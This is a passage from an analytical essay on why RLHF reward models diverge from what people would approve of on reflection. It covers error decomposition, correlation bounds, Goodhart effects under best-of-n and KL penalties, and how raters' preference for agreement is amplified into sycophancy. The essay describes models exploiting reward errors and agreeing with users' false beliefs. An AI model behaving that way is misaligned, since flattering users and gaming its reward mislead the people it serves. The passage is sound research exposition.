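Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick worked every time. For the largest policy, ignoring half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave late in training from 50% to 57% on the science test and from 28% to 30% on the medical one. The decline continued, but more slowly.

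### When the estimate is better than a single rating

A learned estimate that departs from a particular rating is not necessarily further from idealized approval. The rating itself may be an unlucky one. A rating can be written as

H = U + b + e,

where b is the error that raters tend to share about this kind of output and e is a random error that differs from one rating to the next. A reward model rarely sees many ratings of the same output. But it sees similar features in thousands of outputs, and since nothing in the text predicts e, the random errors largely cancel out in what it learns. The shared error b does not cancel, and a model that predicts raters well will reproduce it.

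Suppose the ibuprofen reply deserves a 3 and raters give it an average of 7, with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared error of a single rating is 4² + 2² = 20. A model that has learned the raters' average to within half a point has an average squared error of about 16, nearly all of it from the raters' shared 4-point error. If the raters' average had been right, the average squared error would have been 4 for a single rating and at most 0.25 for the model. Averaging therefore helps most when raters make different mistakes.

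Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough test, using their own choices as the standard. Their larger reward model matched those choices in 78% of comparisons, the same as a typical single labeler. A group of at least three labelers matched them in 84%. Because the model had learned from individual labels, it had some of the advantage of averaging, but its own errors seem to have offset that advantage. The margins of error are about 2 to 4 points, so the model could be slightly better or worse than a single labeler.

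A strong model may also do better than its teachers because it has already learned a lot about the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for fallible human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 consistently did better than that model. When they changed the training to let GPT-4 keep confident answers that differed from the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks.

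The results were much weaker for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues measured the performance gap between each weak teacher and a student trained on correct labels, then calculated how much of it the same student closed when trained by the teacher. Students predicting human preferences between chatbot answers usually closed only about 10% of the gap. They also began to copy their teacher's mistakes as training went on. The researchers warned that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, since pretraining data contains many of them.

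Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* returns to the problem of weak supervision to find out whether language models can speed up research on it. Another reason to study the problem is that models may soon write code too complicated for people to follow, which would make people the weak teachers.

### Predicting experts where answers are hard to check

A prompted language model has not been fitted to a group of raters, so its learning gap depends on how well it predicts their standards. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, gave several models the same instructions as human annotators and asked whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The models' answers had a correlation of between 0.42 and 0.50 with the human judgements, while an older, specialized model trained on such judgements reached 0.59.

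The specialized model may have learned the annotators' habits along with what makes a summary faithful. If so, its smaller learning gap would overstate its advantage on idealized approval. But the prompted models also shared errors. Two of the strongest agreed with each other 89% of the time, although the models matched the human verdicts only 70 to 74% of the time and human annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. Averaging the two models' answers would therefore remove little of their error.

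Research proposals are harder to judge than summaries, because a reader can check a summary against its article but can't check in advance whether a proposal will turn out to be worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test kept only labels in which they had strong confidence. These labels should be closer to idealized approval than quick ratings are, though discussion can also spread one person's mistake to the others. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement with the labels at 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

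The test has only 92 pairs, so the model's score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The score is so uncertain that it is barely distinguishable from guessing, but it rules out a close match with the experts, at least for this model on this test.

The experts may also have lacked the resources to form a considered opinion, a doubt raised by a commenter on a forum version of *TASTE*. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, which reduces the role of luck. They reconstructed the proposals from conference submissions and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. But the reviewers had read the whole paper, so a model that sees only the proposal has to predict their scores from less evidence.

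## When the two gaps multiply under moderate optimization

The rating gap and the learning gap always add up to the total error, but correlations can multiply. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across many outputs, with 1 meaning a perfect linear relationship and 0 meaning none. Under certain conditions, the correlation between learned estimates and idealized approval equals the correlation between estimates and ratings multiplied by the correlation between ratings and idealized approval. If both of those correlations are positive but below 1, the estimates follow idealized approval less closely than they follow ratings.

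### The product rule

The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that U, H and R are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. The second is that R contains no information about U that H lacks, so among outputs with the same rating, those with a higher learned estimate are no better on average. A reward model would meet the second condition if its estimate for each output equaled the rating plus an error unrelated to anything else.

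Measure each quantity in standard deviations from its average over the starting policy's outputs, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The correlation between two quantities is then the average of their product, written E[UR] for U and R. Let p be the correlation between U and H, and q the correlation between H and R. For normal variables, the best prediction of U from H is pH. Under the second assumption, someone who also knew R would make the same prediction. Replacing U with its prediction leaves the average unchanged, so

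corr(U,R) = E[UR] = E[pH × R] = p × E[HR] = pq.

If ratings correlate with idealized approval at 0.7, and learned estimates correlate with ratings at 0.8, then learned estimates correlate with idealized approval at 0.56.

If a developer draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned estimate, that estimate will be on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, assuming the estimates are normally distributed. This average has no exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation for n draws: (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. The chosen output's average position on another variable is 3.24 times that variable's correlation with the learned estimate. This result comes from the statisticians David and Galambos, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner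 Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) applies it to search algorithms. On average, the chosen output is therefore 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on R, but only 2.59 on H and 1.81 on U.

The learned estimate overstates the gain by 1.43 standard deviations, of which 0.65 comes from the learning gap and 0.78 from the rating gap. As a share of the gain in R, the loss is

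1 − pq = (1 − q) + q(1 − p),

or 0.44 = 0.20 + 0.24. The rating gap removes 30%, but only from the 80% that survived the learning gap.

These figures are averages. The same result of David and Galambos implies that the chosen output's idealized approval has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so in roughly 2% of cases the output chosen from 1,000 is worse than an average output of the starting policy.

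A developer who could observe U directly would find an output at 3.24 instead of 1.81, which is a large difference. Liu and colleagues argue that the difference between the best available output and the one that optimization selects matters more than a reward model's average error. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that tabulates these averages, the best of 18 draws lies 1.82 standard deviations above the mean on average, so selecting from 1,000 outputs by learned estimate is about as good as selecting from 18 by idealized approval.

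### Why the loss stays in proportion

The correlations don't depend on n, so neither does the fraction lost. The best of 10 outputs by R averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on R, 1.23 on H and 0.86 on U. The best of 60,000 averages about 4.3, 3.4 and 2.4. In both cases, idealized approval rises 56% as much as the learned estimate. The shortfall grows from 0.68 to about 1.9 standard deviations, in proportion to the gain, and stronger selection never makes the chosen output worse on average.

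Further improvement takes many more outputs, because the highest of n normal draws grows no faster than the square root of 2 log n. Going from 1,000 outputs to 60,000 improves the result only from the equivalent of picking the best of 18 by idealized approval to the equivalent of picking the best of a little over 70.

This model fits the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n, where the gold score followed d(α − βd) and d was the square root of the KL distance. For n between 10 and 60,000, the highest of n normal draws is roughly 1.3 times d, so normal errors predict a gold score that rises almost linearly with d, as the αd term does. Gao and colleagues suggest that random noise in the proxy explains why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score. The βd² term removes 5% of the linear gain at a tenth of the distance to the peak and half of it at the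 peak.

Optimization is therefore "moderate" while that second term is small. With models such as GPT-3, OpenAI typically reached a KL distance of about 10 nats using reinforcement learning before the true objective began to decline. That figure is a guide only to the learning gap, because OpenAI set aside the possibility that human preferences don't capture what matters. Heavy-tailed errors can also end the proportional relationship.

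Gains can be proportional even when errors depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied a goal and an error that are both normally distributed and may depend on each other. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal grows in fixed proportion to the measure under strong selection.

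They also proved that the correlation between the measure and the goal falls towards zero among the selected outputs. In the example above, R and U correlate at 0.56 across all outputs, but at only about 0.21 among the top 1% by R and 0.17 among the top 0.1%. The correlation falls because the top outputs have nearly the same learned estimate, while the part of U that R fails to predict varies as much as it does across all outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law. A developer who checked only high-scoring outputs might conclude that the reward model had stopped working, although selecting for a higher score would still improve the result.

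### Why the top-scoring output is rarely the best one

Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) explains why extreme values of one variable rarely coincide with extreme values of another, even when the two correlate well. For example, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but not the best players of their time. This pattern doesn't require a tradeoff between serve speed and other skills, though there may be one. On a scatter plot, two correlated normal variables form a tilted ellipse, whose highest point is not its rightmost point.

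The shape comes from how many candidates there are at each level of the learned estimate. Out of 100,000 outputs, about 135 have a learned estimate more than 3 standard deviations above average, and only about 3 have one more than 4 above. Those 3 are better on average than the 135, but the larger group has more chances to include an output that is also exceptional in ways R doesn't capture, so the best output is more likely to come from there. The relationship also holds in reverse. Among 1,000 outputs, the one with the highest idealized approval has a learned estimate that averages only 1.81 standard deviations above the mean, and about 35 outputs would score higher than that.

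The top-scoring output is still the developer's best choice, because nobody knows which lower-scoring output is the exceptional one. But the developer should expect less from the top-scoring output than its score suggests.

### How far the product can be wrong

Without the second assumption, the two correlations reveal much less. Split U into the part that H predicts and a leftover part, and do the same for R. If k is the correlation between the two leftovers, then

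corr(U,R) = pq + k√((1 − p²)(1 − q²)).

The product rule holds when k = 0. Since k can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation between U and R can lie anywhere from pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) to pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)). With correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, that range runs from 0.13 to 0.99, so the learned estimate could be anything from an almost useless guide to idealized approval to an almost perfect one.

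Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third. Two positive correlations don't ensure a positive third one, and they studied the problem because researchers are often tempted to combine findings from separate studies. If both correlations are 0.6, the third can be as low as −0.28, and selecting for a high learned estimate would then make outputs worse than average. The third is certain to be positive only if the squares of the first two add up to more than 1, and even two correlations of 0.9 guarantee no more than 0.62.

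The product is still the right average over all the possibilities. Suppose we fix H and choose U and R at random from all the variables with the required correlations to H. Each choice in which the leftovers agree has an equally likely mirror image in which they disagree by the same amount, so k averages zero. With 1,000 outputs, k would usually be within about 0.03 of zero, so the true correlation would be very close to the product.

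That is a good argument for using the product when nothing else is known about how the three quantities are connected. But developers know that a reward model learns from thousands of ratings and that its input is the same text people would consider on reflection. Its leftovers and those of idealized approval have common causes, so it would not be surprising if k were far from zero.

### An estimate that beats the product

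The rating is again H = U + b + e, with shared error b and random error e. Suppose U, b and e are unrelated to one another and have variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.75, respectively. Suppose also that the reward model learns the raters' shared standard exactly, including their bias, but none of the random error, so R = U + b.

H has a variance of 2, so it correlates with U at 1/√2, or 0.71. R correlates with H at 1.25/√(2 × 1.25), or 0.79. Both correlations are nearly the same as in the first example, and their product is again 0.56. But R correlates with U at 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The best of 1,000 outputs by learned estimate is now 2.90 standard deviations above average on U instead of 1.81, which is even better than the best of 1,000 by human rating, which would average 2.29.

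The product rule fails because the learned estimate R contains information that a single rating lacks. If two outputs both received a 7, one may have had a lenient rater and the other a harsh one. R helps tell them apart, since random errors average out over many ratings.

The size of this advantage depends on whether H is a single rating or an average of many. If H were the average of very many ratings, e would disappear and R would equal H. The correlations would be 0.89 and 1, and the product rule would hold. Testing a reward model against single ratings therefore makes the learning gap look larger than testing it against an average of many ratings would, and multiplying the two correlations counts random errors in the ratings against the reward model, which doesn't make them.

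Real reward models seem to have at least some of this advantage. The product can never exceed p, so under the rule a reward model that matches raters imperfectly must be a worse guide to U than a single rating. Yet Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, which was far from matching the labelers perfectly, matched the researchers' choices as often as a typical labeler did (78%). Even if it matched the labelers on 77% of those comparisons, which is probably generous, the product rule predicts that it would match the researchers on only about 70%. This is a rough calculation that converts the match rates to correlations under the normal model.

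### An estimate that falls short of the product

Suppose instead that there is no random error and the shared bias is larger, so that H = U + b and both parts have a variance of 1. The reward model gives the bias twice the weight that raters do, so R = U + 2b. For example, it might have learned that raters like a confident tone, and give confident answers twice as much extra credit as raters do.

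Ratings again correlate with idealized approval at 0.71. The reward model appears excellent because its estimates correlate with ratings at 3/√10, or 0.95. The product of these two correlations is 0.67, but the actual correlation between learned estimates and idealized approval is 1/√5, or 0.45. Of 1,000 outputs, the one with the highest learned estimate is 3.08 standard deviations above average on human ratings but only 1.45 on idealized approval.

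The result is so poor because the reward model counts bias twice. Since b = H − U, the learned estimate R = U + 2b can also be written as R = 2H − U. Among outputs with the same rating, R is therefore always higher for the one that people would approve of less on reflection, because its rating reflects more bias and less quality. The leftovers are perfectly opposed (k = −1), so the correlation between U and R is the lowest that 0.71 and 0.95 allow.

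| Ratings and learned estimate | corr(U,H) | corr(H,R) | Product | Actual corr(U,R) | U for the best of 1,000 by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R adds nothing about U beyond H | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| H = U + b + e, R = U + b | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 2.90 |
| H = U + b, R = U + 2b | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

A developer can usually measure only the correlation between ratings and learned estimates. The reward model that doubles the bias scores highest of the three on this measure but produces the worst outputs. High agreement with raters therefore doesn't rule out that a reward model amplifies a shared bias, though how often real ones do is an empirical question.

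### Information beyond the rating

Real ratings contain both shared bias b and random error e, which push the result in opposite directions. Let the learned estimate be R = U + mb, where m is the weight the reward model gives the bias relative to the weight raters give it. The estimate's actual correlation with U is higher than the product if the variance of e is greater than (m − 1) times the variance of b, and lower if it is smaller. If the reward model doubles the bias (m = 2), the two are equal exactly when b and e have the same variance. If it merely copies the bias (m = 1), the actual correlation is higher whenever ratings contain any random error. Adding unrelated error to the reward model lowers both the actual correlation and the product, but doesn't change which is higher.

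A correlation also treats errors the same wherever they occur. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that in reinforcement learning, some errors in a learned reward slow progress while others have little effect or even speed it up, depending partly on the starting policy. Two reward models with the same correlations could therefore produce different training results, even if they would do equally well in best-of-n under the normal model.

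For selection from a fixed set of outputs, the sign of k determines whether the product is too pessimistic or too optimistic. Developers could estimate the sign by collecting pairs of outputs with the same human rating but very different learned estimates, and asking experts which output in each pair is better. The experts would need plenty of time and must not share the raters' bias. If they usually prefer the output with the higher learned estimate, R contains information about U that the rating lacks, and the product understates how well R tracks U. If they usually prefer the output with the lower estimate, R is rewarding the raters' mistakes, and the product overstates how well R tracks U. The two correlations multiply only if the learned estimate doesn't help predict the experts' choice once the rating is known.

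## How a bias shared by raters is learned and amplified

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, is a well-studied example of an error that raters share and reward models learn. It led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace the error from raters' choices to the learned reward, and then to the optimized policy's behaviour. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization to isolate the effect of the raters' bias.

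### How much raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and then predicted raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Still, no single feature changed the probability that raters chose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

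Some of that agreement may have been deserved, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three datasets they studied. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters picked the more agreeable one 59%, 59% and 52% of the time.

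The lead was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the lead was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

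Raters may also be rewarding tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that, across 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### From raters' choices to a reward difference

Take a prompt x that expresses a false belief. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer y₁ against a correcting answer y₀, can show the reward model which kind raters favour. Let P(y₁ ≻ y₀) be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias is

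B(x) = average of log[P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀))],

where the average is over mixed pairs drawn from the starting policy. Reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds, so if raters' choices fit that model exactly, agreeing answers end up with an average reward exactly B(x) higher than correcting ones. If raters prefer every agreeing answer by 60 to 40, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

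Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose raters prefer 90% of agreeing answers to correcting ones 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so crude that raters prefer them only once in 1,000 comparisons. Raters still choose agreement 54% of the time. But the log-odds for the crude answers are −6.9, which brings the average down to −0.33, so correcting answers have the higher average reward.

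### From a reward difference to behaviour

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) the reward, and β the strength of optimization, which gives the KL penalty a weight of 1/β. The ideal result of training is

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Optimization therefore changes the proportion of agreeing answers by

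Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

This covariance is also taken over the starting policy's answers. It is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If p is the initial proportion of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy almost always corrects a misconception, so optimization has little agreement to amplify.

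In the 60-to-40 case, suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 0.405, every correcting answer gets 0, and 30% of answers agree at the start. At strength 1, m₁ is e^0.405 = 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.15. The change is 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15 = 0.09, so agreement rises to 39%. At strength 5, m₁ is 1.5⁵ = 7.6 and agreement reaches about 76%. The KL distance from the starting policy is then only 0.46 nats, so even a large rise in agreement requires only a small change in the policy.

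Best-of-n can have an equally large effect. Here it returns a correcting answer only if all n draws are correcting, which happens with probability 0.7^n. It therefore returns an agreeing answer 76% of the time with four draws and 97% with ten. A preference of 51 to 49 would have the same effect, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. In practice, rewards vary within each group of answers and the two groups' rewards overlap, which weakens the effect.

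The reward model in this example reproduces the raters' preference perfectly, so it has no learning gap. Suppose that on reflection people would score agreeing answers 1 point lower than correcting ones. As the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 76%, the average reward increases by 0.19 while idealized approval falls by 0.46. Raters still overrate each agreeing answer by the same amount, but the average rating gap grows from 0.42 to 1.08 because the policy produces more agreeing answers.

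### How a few extreme scores can reverse the direction

When optimization is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When it is strong, m₁ and m₀ depend mostly on the highest rewards in each group. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a case where every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and correcting answers have a reward of 0, except for a rare few with a much higher reward. Suppose 30% of all answers agree at the start and 1% of correcting answers have a reward of 3. Agreement rises to 49% at β = 1 but falls below 10% at β = 3, because each of those rare answers then has a weight of e⁹, or about 8,100, compared with e³, or about 20, for each agreeing answer.

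The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while 1% of agreeing answers have a reward of 3 and the other agreeing answers have a reward of 0. Agreement then falls from 30% to 16% at strength 1 but rises to 64% at strength 3. Best-of-10 returns an agreeing answer about 3% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so about 95% of the time. A developer who tested only mild optimization would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

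Very low scores can mislead too. In the example with crude answers, agreement has the lower average reward, yet optimization at strength 1 raises agreement from 30% to 37%, because it almost eliminates the crude answers and increases the share of the agreeing answers that raters like.

### When a poor fit hides the bias

Real reward models don't reproduce raters' choices exactly. Let ε be the average absolute difference, over mixed pairs, between the true probability that raters pick the agreeing answer and the reward model's prediction. If all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then Theorem 5 of Shapira and colleagues states that

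average reward difference ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the raters' bias B(x) exceeds the error term ε / (δ(1 − δ)), the learned reward must favour agreement. Otherwise, a poor fit may hide the bias. With a bias of 0.405 and δ = 0.2, an average prediction error ε of about 6.5 percentage points is enough to remove the guarantee. The same reasoning limits the learned bias to at most B(x) + ε / (δ(1 − δ)), so a poor fit can also exaggerate the raters' bias.

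Shapira and colleagues prove that masking can happen by constructing a case with two agreeing and two correcting answers. The mixed-pair bias is 0.316 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.066 lower on average, so the learning gap more than offsets the raters' bias. This happens because the raters usually prefer answer c to b, b to d, and d to c, a cycle that no single scale of quality can represent.

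The case is less striking if we count choices instead of averaging log-odds. The positive bias comes from one pairing, in which raters pick the agreeing answer 98% of the time. Across all mixed pairs, they pick it only 48% of the time, so this isn't a case where raters usually choose agreement and the reward model obscures it.

Some evidence suggests that the two gaps can offset each other in real reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to 100 opinionated questions to make them more sycophantic. People preferred the sycophantic versions about half the time. Four reward models favoured them at a similar or slightly lower rate, while three prompted language models chose them 75 to 85% of the time. So the learning gap added a large bias towards sycophancy in the prompted models but not in the reward models.

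The reward models came close to the overall rate, but they disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 41% of the individual pairs. Also, the sample rewrite mainly adds praise for the user's question, which is different from endorsing a false belief.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three models, regardless of size.

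Next, they ran best-of-n on a different policy without telling it to agree or correct. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. For any fixed set of answers, the change in agreement is n × Cov(A, Q^(n−1)), where A measures an answer's agreement and Q is the proportion of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than it, so the sign of the covariance gives the direction. The useful finding is that a difference measured on one model's instructed answers also predicted how sycophancy changed in another model's ordinary answers.

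Correction received the higher reward on most prompts, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of each reward difference. A public model trained with proximal policy optimization was more sycophantic across all the prompts than it was before that training. But the researchers had not trained it themselves, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rewards they measured.

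They also acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured the encouraging style of the agreeing answers, since they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. Nobody rated the answers, so the experiment tests the link between reward and behaviour but not the one between raters' bias and reward.

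### Whether training amplifies the bias in practice

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues experimented with the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. Using this preference model to select the best of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy: matching answers to the user's beliefs and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work became more biased towards their opinions.

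The researchers also had a model write sycophantic replies to common misconceptions, and used the preference model to select the best of 4,096 for each. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when they used an ideal scorer that always favoured the truth. The 4,096 replies often included truthful ones, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

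A bias can also grow steadily during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasized either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 steps, models trained with the first kind of rubric endorsed claims that needed correcting 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained with the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was about 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had chosen values that were likely to make judges reward agreement, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

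Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found much weaker effects in complete training pipelines. They used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open model families after each training stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, fine-tuning on example answers had already brought the model to at least 92% of its later score.

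Part of the explanation may be that some models had little room to become more sycophantic. If a model already agrees 92% of the time, a reward difference of 0.405 at strength 1 adds less than 3 points. But on a benchmark with scores between 51% and 61%, preference training lowered sycophancy in two of the three models, so the reward there probably didn't favour agreement. The example answers might also have passed on some of the bias, because many came from models that had already gone through preference training.

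### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λA(x, y), with λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}.

In the 60-to-40 example, λ is 0.405 at every strength, which cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected policy is provably the closest to the result of ordinary training. The correction prevents amplification but does not remove sycophancy already in the starting policy.

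The right penalty, λ, can depend on the strength of optimization. In the example where 1% of agreeing answers have a reward of 3, λ is zero at strength 1 and 0.47 at strength 3. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value that stops agreement from rising on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

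The penalty also requires reliably detecting both false beliefs and agreement with them. An answer can endorse a belief by omission, and a detector may misclassify that answer as neutral. Strong optimization would then favour forms of agreement that the detector misses. The detector is also a learned estimate, so it adds a new learning gap.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar penalty. They trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a model give feedback on 300 poems, using best-of-n to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses. Selecting with the penalized reward made the feedback's tone depend less on whether the user liked the poem, whereas selecting with the original reward made it depend more. They did not test the method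 in reinforcement learning, where optimization can exploit a detector's mistakes more heavily, and they warn that such classifiers can be brittle. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction end to end, so how much of the benefit of preference training it would preserve is unknown.

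## What happens under extreme optimization

The learned estimate is the sum of idealized approval and two errors:

R = U + (H − U) + (R − H).

The first bracket is the rating error and the second is the learning error. An output can get an extremely high score because people would approve of it on reflection, because raters overrate it, or because the reward model overestimates its rating. Under very strong optimization, the result depends on which of these three terms reaches extreme values most often.

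### How one error takes over

If both errors follow normal curves, a very high total usually comes from several moderately high terms. For two independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, both exceed 2 about eight times as often as either exceeds 4. Idealized approval is also one of the terms in the total, so it keeps rising with the learned estimate.

Heavy tails reverse this pattern. Suppose that, for any t above 1, the rating error exceeds t with probability t^−3 and the learning error with probability t^−2. At least one of them then exceeds 10 about 34 times as often as both exceed 5, so a large total error usually comes from a single large term. The larger the total, the more likely that term is the learning error. At t = 10 the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, so the learning error accounts for about 91% of the cases where an error exceeds t, and this share rises to 99% at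 t = 100.

Suppose also that U has a standard normal distribution, independent of both errors, and a developer draws 10,000 outputs. The largest learning error will be around 100, the largest rating error around 22 and the highest idealized approval around 4. The output with the highest learned estimate will usually be the one with the largest learning error, and its rating and idealized approval will usually be ordinary. The gaps don't multiply here, and the product rule doesn't apply because the learning error's infinite variance leaves R without a defined correlation with H or U.

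New ratings would expose this failure. If the rating error had the heavier tail instead, raters would confirm the high score, because the chosen output would have an extreme rating error and an ordinary learning error.

Idealized approval falls back because quality stops helping an output reach the top. An output that is one point better than another needs one point less error to pass the same threshold. If the error has a t^−2 tail, the better output is 23% more likely to pass a threshold of 10, but only 2% more likely to pass a threshold of 100. If the error is standard normal, the advantage grows with the threshold, and the better output is about 110 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5 and 15,000 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. An exponential tail is the boundary between these two cases, because the advantage is the same at every threshold.

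In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both outcomes for errors that are independent of U. If the error's tail is light enough and U has no upper limit, the expected U of outputs that pass a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and U's is sufficiently lighter, expected U returns to its starting average. They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves the developer no worse off than before optimization. If U has the heaviest tail, a high score becomes an excellent sign of quality, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows for power laws.

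A high correlation doesn't prevent the decline. For a bounded goal and a power-law error, the same paper estimates that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the measure and the goal correlate at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated best-of-n with a bounded U and up to 512 draws. Quality kept rising with normal errors and never clearly declined with exponential-type ones. With the heaviest-tailed errors, it rose and then fell at all six correlations tested, though the fall was later and smaller at higher correlations. With one error distribution, whose tail was heavy in theory but close to normal in practice, quality was still rising at 512 draws. A developer who sees steady improvement up to some n therefore can't conclude that it will continue.

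### Why a distance penalty may not help

Developers usually restrain optimization by penalizing KL distance from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance.

The proof uses a policy that produces very high-scoring outputs slightly more often than the starting policy does. Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds t with probability t^−2. One output in a million then scores above 1,000, and those outputs average 2,000. If a new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward is about 20 points higher, at a KL distance of only 0.08 nats from the starting policy. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the gain is still about 20 points but the distance falls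 to 0.00015 nats.

Idealized approval barely changes in the second case, because 99.999% of answers come from the old distribution. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if U has a light tail, a policy very close to the starting one can't have a much higher average U. The reward can therefore rise greatly while average U stays about the same. The theorem concerns the total error, so a heavy tail in either the rating error or the learning error can be enough to cause this.

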